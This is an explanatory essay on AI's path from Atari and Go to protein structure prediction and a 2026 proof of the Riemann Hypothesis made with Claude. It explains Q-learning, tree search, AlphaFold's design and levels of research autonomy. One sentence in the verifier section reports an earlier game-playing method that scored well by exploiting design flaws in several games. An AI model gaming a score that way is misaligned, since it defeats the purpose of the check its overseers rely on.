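# How long AI took to move from playing games to doing scientific research

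## What is being timed

Artificial intelligence went from simple video games to research mathematics in twelve years and eleven months. The starting point is December 2013, when DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, published its first results on Atari games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned seven games from the picture on the screen and beat an expert human player at three of them. The end point is 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

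No single system went from playing games to doing scientific research. The Atari program was a neural network that output one number for each possible joystick action, 4 to 18 depending on the game, and it could not take a question about prime numbers as input. Methods, people, computing power and ideas did carry over. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, traces one line of methods from AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that he calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. But in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) also concedes that the company's science models are "highly specialized". In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) recalls that Hassabis asked him to set up DeepMind's science programme because the results on Atari and Go had persuaded Hassabis that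 the technology was ready. Both men are describing their own company's history. The influence of the game-playing work on Claude, which a different company built, is harder to trace, and neither account covers it.

AI in science also predates the game-playing systems timed here. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts the story in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements at the level of an expert. It also describes Ross King's own Adam, one of the first robot scientists, which chose and ran experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s. A clock that starts in 2013 therefore times only one family of methods, neural networks that learn from rewards or from text.

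### A program in a maze

A program that has to find its way out of a maze can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The program is the *agent*. It chooses an action (a step north, south, east or west), observes the result and chooses again. The maze is the *environment*, meaning whatever the agent acts on and gets results from. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for any other step. *Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. Nobody shows the program the route. It sometimes reaches the exit by trial and error, and it becomes more likely to repeat the choices that got it there.

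The awkward part is working out which choices those were, since only the last step earned anything. The usual solution is to give every step a value that shrinks with its distance from the reward:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the square the agent stands on, a is the step it takes, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the square where it lands, and a′ is any step open to it from there. The factor γ (gamma) is a discount, say 0.9. Stepping through the exit is worth 1. The step before that earns no reward but leads to a square where the best move is worth 1, so its value is 0.9, and the step before that has a value of 0.81. Over many runs these values spread backwards from the exit, until the agent can pick the action with the highest value from any square in the maze. Mnih and colleagues built their Atari program on the same rule, averaged over chance events. They pointed out that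 in a video game the feedback on an action may arrive thousands of steps later.

For a small maze, the program can keep its values in a table with a row for each square. A game screen can show far too many different pictures for that, and a table has no values for a picture that isn't already in it. The program instead uses a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. The network takes in a picture and produces values, and training adjusts the numbers little by little until the values fit. Because similar pictures tend to get similar values, the network can handle new screens. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the Atari work as end-to-end learning, which means that the network went straight from raw pixels to joystick actions without anyone programming in what a ball or a paddle looks like.

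A *language model* is also a neural network, but it learns by predicting very large amounts of text. If it is given a written description of the maze, it will produce a route without ever having moved through the maze, because a route is what usually follows in that kind of text. The route may be right or may only read like a right one, which is a serious weakness over a long argument. Kohli recalls that early language models struggled with even basic mathematical reasoning because they made up steps along the way. If the model is connected to the maze so that it can take a step and read the result, it becomes an agent too.

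The maze still needs a *verifier*, something to judge the proposed route. A few lines of code can follow the route and report whether it ends at the exit. Writing that code is much easier than solving a large maze, and much of the progress since 2013 depends on this difference. A game's rules and score serve as its verifier. A set of tests can verify a computer program, and an experiment can verify a chemical. For mathematics, the verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write proofs so that a computer can check every step. In a talk on Lean, its creator de Moura (2025) presented theorem proving as an interactive game with its own "game board". The comparison is fairly exact. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step of the proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it, so a method that searches for good moves in Go could also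 search for steps in a proof. Lean also dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

A verifier can only check an answer against what someone has written down. If the builder of a maze marks the wrong square as the exit, the checking code will pass a route to that square. The problem is as old as the Atari work, in which Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method whose strategies scored well by exploiting design flaws in several of the games. Lean has the same limit. It confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. The groups that checked Alpöge's work therefore vouched for the statement and the proof separately, in the announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate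 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Experiments are slower and noisier verifiers, but they have one merit. As King puts it, "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world may be hard to interpret but does not try to deceive anyone.

### Four dates for each line of work

Asking when AI learned to do something invites at least four answers. For each line of work, the milestone dates are:

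1. First demonstration: someone shows a system doing some version of the task, however small.
2. Expert level: the system matches skilled people in a comparison with stated rules.
3. First result confirmed by outsiders: people who did not build the system check something new that it produced, and it holds up.
4. Routine use by scientists: researchers with no tie to the builders use it as an ordinary part of their work.

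A first demonstration, expert-level performance, a confirmed discovery and wider use can lie years apart. Suppose a program proposes glues for use in seawater. In its first year, its builders show that it can rank ten known glues in the right order. Three years later, it matches experienced chemists at predicting which of 200 new mixtures will hold. Two years after that, a shipyard's laboratory mixes a glue that only the program had suggested, soaks it for months and finds that it works. Chemists elsewhere do not start using the program until year eleven, because the software ran only on its builders' machines, the data covered one type of steel, and no certifying body would accept a prediction in place of a test. Counting from the first demonstration, the program took three years to match experts and ten to reach other chemists, so either figure could be reported as the total. The causes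 of delay also differ. Faster computers might have shortened the early stages but would have done very little to make a certifying body accept predictions.

According to Kohli, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was the best in the world in 2018 but was not accurate enough for scientists to use until the redesigned version of 2020. This is why the four dates do not include when a system became the best available.

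Expert level is probably the hardest of them to define, since it depends so much on the expert. In the Atari paper, the human benchmark was the median score of a skilled player after about two hours with each game. By that measure, a program with the same design had, in the same month, reached expert level at Pong but was far below it at Seaquest.

We date outside confirmation to the day independent people checked the result, rather than to later recognition in prizes or textbooks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), computers checked the Riemann proof within a day, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not yet decided what to do about a proof made with AI, according to its president, as reported in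 The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The dates also do not always fall in order, since routine use can come before expert level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, although more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in. The fourth date barely applies to games, because scientists do not need a program that plays Pong.

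### Tool, assistant, automated science

We also need to specify how much of the work the AI does. A *tool* answers one kind of question. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, but people choose the protein and interpret the result. King insists that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, because people have normally defined the problem, picked the training data and decided what counts as success before the model starts. The levels measure how much is left for people to do, so a tool can rank low and still be very valuable. More than three million scientists have used AlphaFold's database, by Kohli's figures, and the work won a share of a Nobel Prize.

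An *assistant* does defined tasks under direction. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is an example. The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and says that by its own measurements it had one by September 2026. The boundary between tools and assistants is blurry, because the same model could be either depending on what someone asks it to do. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) counts ChatGPT as a tool when it helps with text, and reserves "assistant" for systems that gather information and run simulations by themselves while people set the scope and interpret the results.

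*Automated science* means that AI carries a research project from question to checked result, with people supervising but not doing the steps. The steps include reviewing what is already known, forming a hypothesis, designing and running a test, interpreting the result and revising the hypothesis if it fails. This is close to what King calls an AI Scientist, and to the "Scientist" role in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025), though that role requires AI to handle only larger portions of the research loop, with limited step-by-step help. King's "self-driving laboratory", which picks, runs and analyses its own experiments, meets part of the definition. People choose its domain and often its target, so whether it qualifies depends on how much of the project is left for it to do.

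Forecasters want to date the arrival of *useful* automated science, which also requires that the results matter to people in the field and come regularly. A person may still supply the question. King lists spotting important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things humans still do better, so a definition that required it would describe a different and harder target, though some would call this one too lenient. Supervising can mean setting limits, approving costs or stopping the work. If a person chooses the approach or repairs the argument partway through, the AI is assisting.

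The Riemann proof does not meet that test. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude acted as a very strong assistant, which supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". An earlier, partial result on the same mathematics, which Anthropic describes as the unintended by-product of another request, comes somewhat closer to automated science.

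Forecasters often have different levels in mind, so their dates can seem to disagree about the speed of progress when they refer to different achievements. The following three forecasts, for example, could all be right. OpenAI is aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company describes it as working under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, which is harder. Both descriptions cover only AI research, not science as a whole. Kohli expects AI to have "enabled" dozens of Nobel-quality breakthroughs within five years. A tool could do that, and AlphaFold arguably has done it once, so he could be right even if no science is automated. King's date for AI systems capable of automating Nobel-quality discoveries is 2050, the goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge, and he thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

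### Why the interval interests forecasters

Anyone trying to estimate the time left has little history to go on. Test scores show how quickly systems improve at tests, but much less about how long a technique takes to get from an exercise to something a working scientist wants. The years between Atari and the Riemann Hypothesis are one of the few records of AI methods spreading from toy problems to real ones, with dated, published results.

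People chose this record knowing how it ended, though. About twenty years before the Atari paper, a program called TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon by playing against itself, using a closely related method. Mnih and colleagues recount that attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Starting the clock at TD-Gammon would add about two decades to the interval, and a forecaster looking at the record in, say, 2005 might reasonably have decided that the method was not spreading at all.

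At both end points, a computer could also mark the work easily and as often as anyone liked, which is not true of most science. An Atari game keeps score, and Lean checks proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. If that is right, the thirteen years measure how long AI took to spread among problems that a computer can mark, and they are weak evidence about fields like biology, where each answer can take months. The time that AlphaFold and the robot laboratories took is better evidence for biology and chemistry, because their answers had to agree with measurements of the physical world.

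## Game-playing agents, 2013 to 2020

DeepMind's Atari agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), chose joystick actions from images of the screen. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to a grey image 84 pixels square and stacked the last four, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network used this stack to estimate the future score that would follow each available action. The agent took the action with the highest estimate and repeated it for four frames, which saved computing time. In Space Invaders, the four-frame interval made the lasers invisible because they blink at the same rate, so the researchers used three frames. They changed no other setting between the seven games.

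### One Q-learning update

At first the estimates are random. Q-learning, the training method, corrects them a little after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the maze, except that s is now the stack of frames and r is the change in the game score. The step size, α (alpha), is new and sets how far one experience can move the estimate. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right".

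In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Suppose the estimate for moving left is 2.0. The agent moves left, a brick breaks, and r is 1. On the next screen, the best action has an estimate of 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the corrected figure is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the old estimate was too low by 1.7. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. Only 1 point of the 3.7 was actually scored, and the other 2.7 is itself an estimate. The method works because the agent keeps scoring real points, which make the estimates more accurate over millions of updates.

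A neural network has no table entry to overwrite, so training adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the squared error, here 1.7² = 2.89. The same adjustment shifts the estimates for other screens, including the one that supplied the 3.0, so the target moves during training. Earlier researchers had shown that this could make the estimates diverge, and most of the field had gone back to simpler functions. Mnih and colleagues relied on *experience replay*, in which the program stored its last million frames of play and trained on small random samples from them, rather than on a run of nearly identical consecutive frames. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind later switched replay off.

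The agent also had to try actions it did not yet rate highly. It began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

### What the Atari agent could and could not play

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so DeepMind reported its 2015 results on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. The last column below shows the 2013 scores on the same scale, except that 100 is the score of the 2013 paper's human player.

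| Game | Random play | Agent | Human | Agent on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes performance on Beam Rider as close to human, which seems generous. It attributes the weak results in the bottom three games to their needing strategies that span long stretches of play.

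The follow-up, published in Nature in February 2015, covered 49 games with one agent design. The agent scored more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of them, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the player must climb ladders, time jumps and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points. Random joystick movements almost never produce the whole sequence, so the reward r stays at zero and the update has nothing to spread backwards. In an extreme case where only one sequence of ten actions would work, with 18 options for each action, an agent choosing at random would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

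In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started the agent's training runs from points that people had already reached in the game. Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye improved substantially, but only because people had done the exploring. *Learning to Play* dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with a system that added a controller to manage how the agent learned in each game. The full set therefore took about seven years, compared with just over two for Go, which most people would call the harder problem.

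### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. No computer can examine more than a tiny fraction of either. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used one neural network to limit its search to plausible moves and another to judge positions without playing every line out to the end.

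The *policy network* proposes moves. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from human games on an internet Go server, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy then improved through *self-play*, playing against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made the copy more likely to play the moves from games it had won. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

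The *value network* estimates who is winning. It first learned from complete human games and largely memorised them, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share a final result. The researchers fixed this by generating 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

A *tree search* combines the two. It builds up a branching record of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each branch, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of:

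Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of simulations in which the player made move a from position s. P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives that move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total number of tries from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

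Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has had 90 visits, with an average result of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.40. Its total is 0.50 + 0.40 × 10/91, or about 0.54. Move B has had 10 visits, with an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.20, but its total is 0.45 + 0.20 × 10/11, or about 0.63. The search therefore tries B next. If B keeps averaging 0.45, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and A has the higher total again by B's 21st visit.

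When a simulation reaches a position that is not in the recorded tree, AlphaGo adds the position and evaluates it. Half of the evaluation comes from the value network, and half from a very fast, crude playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo then includes the result in the average for every move along the path. After all the simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

Surprisingly, in the paper's experiments, the original policy network, which imitated human players, guided the search better than the stronger copy trained through self-play. The researchers presume this is because people consider a wider range of good moves, whereas self-play had narrowed the copy towards a single best move.

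AlphaGo took surprisingly little from the Atari agent. Both programs fed a picture-like grid into the same general kind of network, and several researchers worked on both. But AlphaGo did not use the Atari agent's Q-learning. Go programs had already reached strong amateur level with tree search, and AlphaGo added deep networks to that search.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Move 37

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before, and many had expected it to take at least ten more years.

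Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale where 9 is the highest. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a stronger opponent in Seoul, Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. The match is best known for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which professional commentators initially thought was a mistake. Hassabis says that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

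The selection formula allows such a move. A low probability from the policy network gives the move a small bonus, so the search rarely visits it at first. But if those few visits go well, the high average in the first term makes the search visit it much more often. A program that began by imitating people could therefore play a move that people would not. Still, this is only one striking move from a five-game match, and Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go rather than just finding a new way to play it.

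### Removing the human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo trained without human games. It started by playing random moves. It used one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and it dropped the crude playouts.

With no human moves to copy, the program used its own search as the teacher. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but after 1,600 simulations the search has spent 60% of its visits on it. The search has looked ahead and the network has not, so 60% is probably the better figure, and training pushes the network towards it. The next search then starts from better suggestions and produces better targets still. In symbols, training reduces this quantity:

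(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the gap between the network's predicted result, v, and the actual result, z (+1 or −1). The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, approach the search's, π. The third discourages extreme values among the network's adjustable numbers, θ, and c sets its strength.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

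The network design had also changed, so the 100–0 score alone does not show that human examples had been holding the program back. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the new type of network added about 600 points and merging the two networks added about another 600. A cleaner comparison used a network of the same design trained on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program, but lost to that program after less than a day of self-training. Search mattered at least as much as the training data. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan.

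### Removing the Go-specific design

AlphaGo Zero still contained features that suited only Go. It relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, which is untrue of chess, and it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) described AlphaZero, a version without these features. AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings, though the programmers still supplied the rules.

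| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on decades of hand-built knowledge. AlphaZero's neural network let it search much more selectively, examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

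AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games. One such chip would have needed about five years. The chess match also gave each program a fixed one minute per move, which is unusual in competition between people or programs. DeepMind (2018) later reported a fuller test at three hours per game, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of openings, so the result does not seem to have depended on the conditions of the first match. The Next Web (2018) reported that the final version trained for 13 days on Go, rather than 34 hours.

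### Removing the rules

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to look ahead, because it used them to work out exactly which position would follow each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in Nature in December 2020, learned a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turned the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another predicted how an action would change that list and what reward would follow, and a third estimated good moves and the likely result from each list. The tree search ran on these predicted lists. The lists had to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and results, but they did not have to resemble a real board.

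MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. It brought together the work on board games and video games by using tree search in video games without being given their rules. The game itself still enforced the rules and determined the winner.

### Why games suited these methods

A trial in a game takes almost no time or resources. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 every second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The practice games were also real chess games, whereas a robot that learns in a simulation has to cope with whatever the simulation left out.

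Games also measure success exactly, but an exact score is not enough if it hardly ever changes, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Self-play avoids this problem in board games because the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so even a beginner playing at random wins about half the time.

Finally, every possible action in these games can be listed in advance. AlphaZero's network had 362 outputs for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi, which covered every move the rules could allow, so the search could give each move a probability and a visit count. It is much less obvious how to list every experiment a chemist might try, or every definition that might help a mathematician.

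### One network, one game

AlphaZero was a general method, but Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing learned in chess shortened the training in shogi. The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because its input was a board of 8 by 8 squares described in 119 layers, whereas the Go network's was 19 by 19 points in 17 layers. The Atari agents also kept the same design across games but had to be trained from scratch on each one.

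DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, was an early attempt to use one network for many tasks. It had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converted screens, words, joystick actions and the positions of the arm's joints into sequences of numbers and learned to predict what came next, much as a language model does with text. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored more than halfway from random play to expert performance.

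Half of an expert's score is a low threshold. On the control tasks, Gato also learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, each of which researchers had first trained on a single task. This made it closer to the first stage of AlphaGo, which copied human players, than to AlphaGo Zero. Gato showed that one network could have many skills, but not that it could discover them.

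## AlphaFold: from Go to protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the *sequence*, is easy to read from the gene, but measuring the shape takes months or years in a laboratory. By 2021, biologists had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins out of billions of known sequences, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

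In principle, a computer should be able to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed, using the enzyme ribonuclease, that the sequence alone can determine how a chain folds. The folded shape is the lowest-energy arrangement the chain can reach, so predicting it looked like a physics problem. But a chain can bend in an astronomical number of ways, and many arrangements have less energy than any similar arrangement without having the least overall. Rothman recounts in *Starting at Go* (2023) that even as computers got exponentially faster, they could do the calculation only for the simplest cases.

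### A blind test every two years

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but some of them may have already known the shapes they were predicting. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has published. Entrants predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with laboratory measurements without knowing who made them.

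The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as they can. They then calculate the percentage of amino acids in which a chosen carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) of its measured position, and average the four percentages. If the figures are 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%, the GDT is 82.

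Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) give a rough guide to the scale in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details start to be right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data. The group, who were assessors in 2020, describe poor results in the early rounds. The New York Times headlined its 1997 report "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and after some improvement, progress largely stalled from 2002 to 2016.

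### Clues from evolution

Researchers made progress by comparing related proteins across species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may keep working only when the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related sequences, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are neighbours in the folded protein even if they are far apart along the chain.

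Positions can also change together without touching, for example because both touch a third position. From around 2010, researchers dealt with this by analysing all the pairs at once, and by 2017 neural networks were producing good maps of which positions were close together, even for proteins with few known relatives. Academic groups had done all of this before DeepMind entered the competition.

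### The 2018 system

The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between positions in a protein. Senior, Evans and colleagues trained the network on 29,427 protein sections with known shapes, as they describe in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020). For each pair of positions in a new protein, the network gave a probability for each of 64 distance bands between 2 and 22 Å.

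A second step looked for a shape that fitted these probabilities, by making this total as small as possible:

V = −Σ log P(dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between positions i and j in the shape being tested, P is the probability the network gave to that distance, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. A pair adds about 0.5 to the total if the network gave its distance a probability of 60%, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The program started with a rough shape and repeatedly adjusted the angles along the chain in whichever direction lowered the total, a procedure called gradient descent. DeepMind switched to this method from a more complicated way of assembling the shape partway through the competition.

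At CASP13 in 2018, AlphaFold predicted high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections that had no known related structure usable as a template. The next best method did so for 14. CASP also ranks groups by their total z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above the average entry. In the hardest category, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered his own system, estimated that this was about two rounds' worth of progress in one. In a blog post written just after the meeting, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he attributed about half of the gain to simple, good ideas and half to engineering. A few weeks earlier, the academic Jinbo Xu had independently published a method that also predicted distances. AlQuraishi thought the problem of getting the overall shape right might be solved in two more rounds, or four years, if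 the trend held, but it took only one round.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind first tried to improve the 2018 system. After about six months, Hassabis decided it would never be accurate enough for biologists and told the team to start again. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one, according to an interview that Rothman quotes.

AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict the positions of a protein's atoms. Its inputs are the protein's own sequence, an aligned set of related sequences and, where they exist, a few measured structures of related proteins. The network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other holds information about how each pair of positions lies relative to each other. The network updates each table using the other, over 48 rounds.

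Geometry limits what the second table can contain. If position A is 5 Å from position B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. The designers therefore made the network update the entry for each pair of positions using the entries that link those two positions to a third. Much of this updating uses *attention*, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input matter most for each step.

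The last part of the network builds the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them until they form a protein. The chain can break during this process, which lets all parts of the protein adjust at the same time. The result then goes back through the whole network three more times. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, so biologists can see which parts to distrust.

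DeepMind trained the network mainly by *supervised learning*, adjusting it to bring its predictions closer to known answers. The answers came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling for decades. The team also hid some amino acids in the related sequences and trained the network to fill them in, much as one can train a language model to fill in missing words.

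Training on measured shapes alone was enough for high accuracy, but adding predicted shapes improved it considerably. The researchers used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences that had no measured shape. They kept the predictions that the network rated as reliable, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured shapes.

### CASP14 and a structure nobody could solve

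At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, according to Smith's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). The best scores on hard targets had been around 40 in 2016 and roughly 60 in 2018. Its median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold 2's summed z-score was 244.0, and its closest competitor's was 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. These totals cover many more targets than the 2018 figures for the hardest category, so only the ratios are worth comparing.

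The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have leaked. For almost a decade they had held X-ray data on this protein, a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane, but could not turn the data into a structure without a good enough starting model. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as the starting model, they readily solved the structure. Other groups' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use for this.

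### How much came from AlphaGo

AlphaFold 2 learned from labelled examples. The closest thing in AlphaGo is its early training on human games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. AlphaFold 2 had no opponent, no reward for winning and no tree of possible moves, so the common account that the method that won at Go went on to solve protein folding is mostly wrong as a description of the method. Hassabis comes close to that account when he writes that DeepMind has since applied AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach" to "many other areas" of science, which implies that proteins were the first.

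Self-play would have been hard to use for proteins. A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, but no program could check whether a predicted structure was correct. If one had existed, the physics approach would probably have worked long before. The network did train on 350,000 of its own predictions, which is a little like self-play, but it had only its own estimates of which ones to trust, so any correction had to come from the measured structures.

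DeepMind turned AlphaGo into AlphaZero by removing features that suited only Go, but it built AlphaFold 2 around the geometry of proteins, with 32 component algorithms by Rothman's count. The 2018 version of AlphaFold used the same general type of network as AlphaGo, one developed for recognising images. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention instead, so its design is closer to that of language models than to AlphaGo's. AlQuraishi noticed one idea that AlphaFold may have borrowed from reinforcement learning. DeepMind had recently published work on predicting a whole distribution of rewards rather than an average, and AlphaFold predicted a whole distribution of distances. He did not know whether one had influenced the other.

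The link through people is much stronger. Hassabis says the protein project started "roughly the day we came back" from the match in Seoul. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the Atari paper, also co-wrote both AlphaFold papers. But John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2, came from protein physics. He had worked on simulating proteins at D. E. Shaw Research and finished a doctorate on predicting their structure before joining DeepMind in 2017.

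DeepMind also brought engineers who could train large networks and try many designs quickly. AlQuraishi noted that academic laboratories had almost no such engineers, and that rival groups kept their methods secret until each round of CASP was over, while DeepMind's team of about ten could share results constantly. Earlier success with large neural networks probably helped too, since it is easier to stay with a design that is getting worse if the last two risky projects succeeded. This is a guess about motives, but it fits Kohli's account of how AlphaGo raised Hassabis's confidence.

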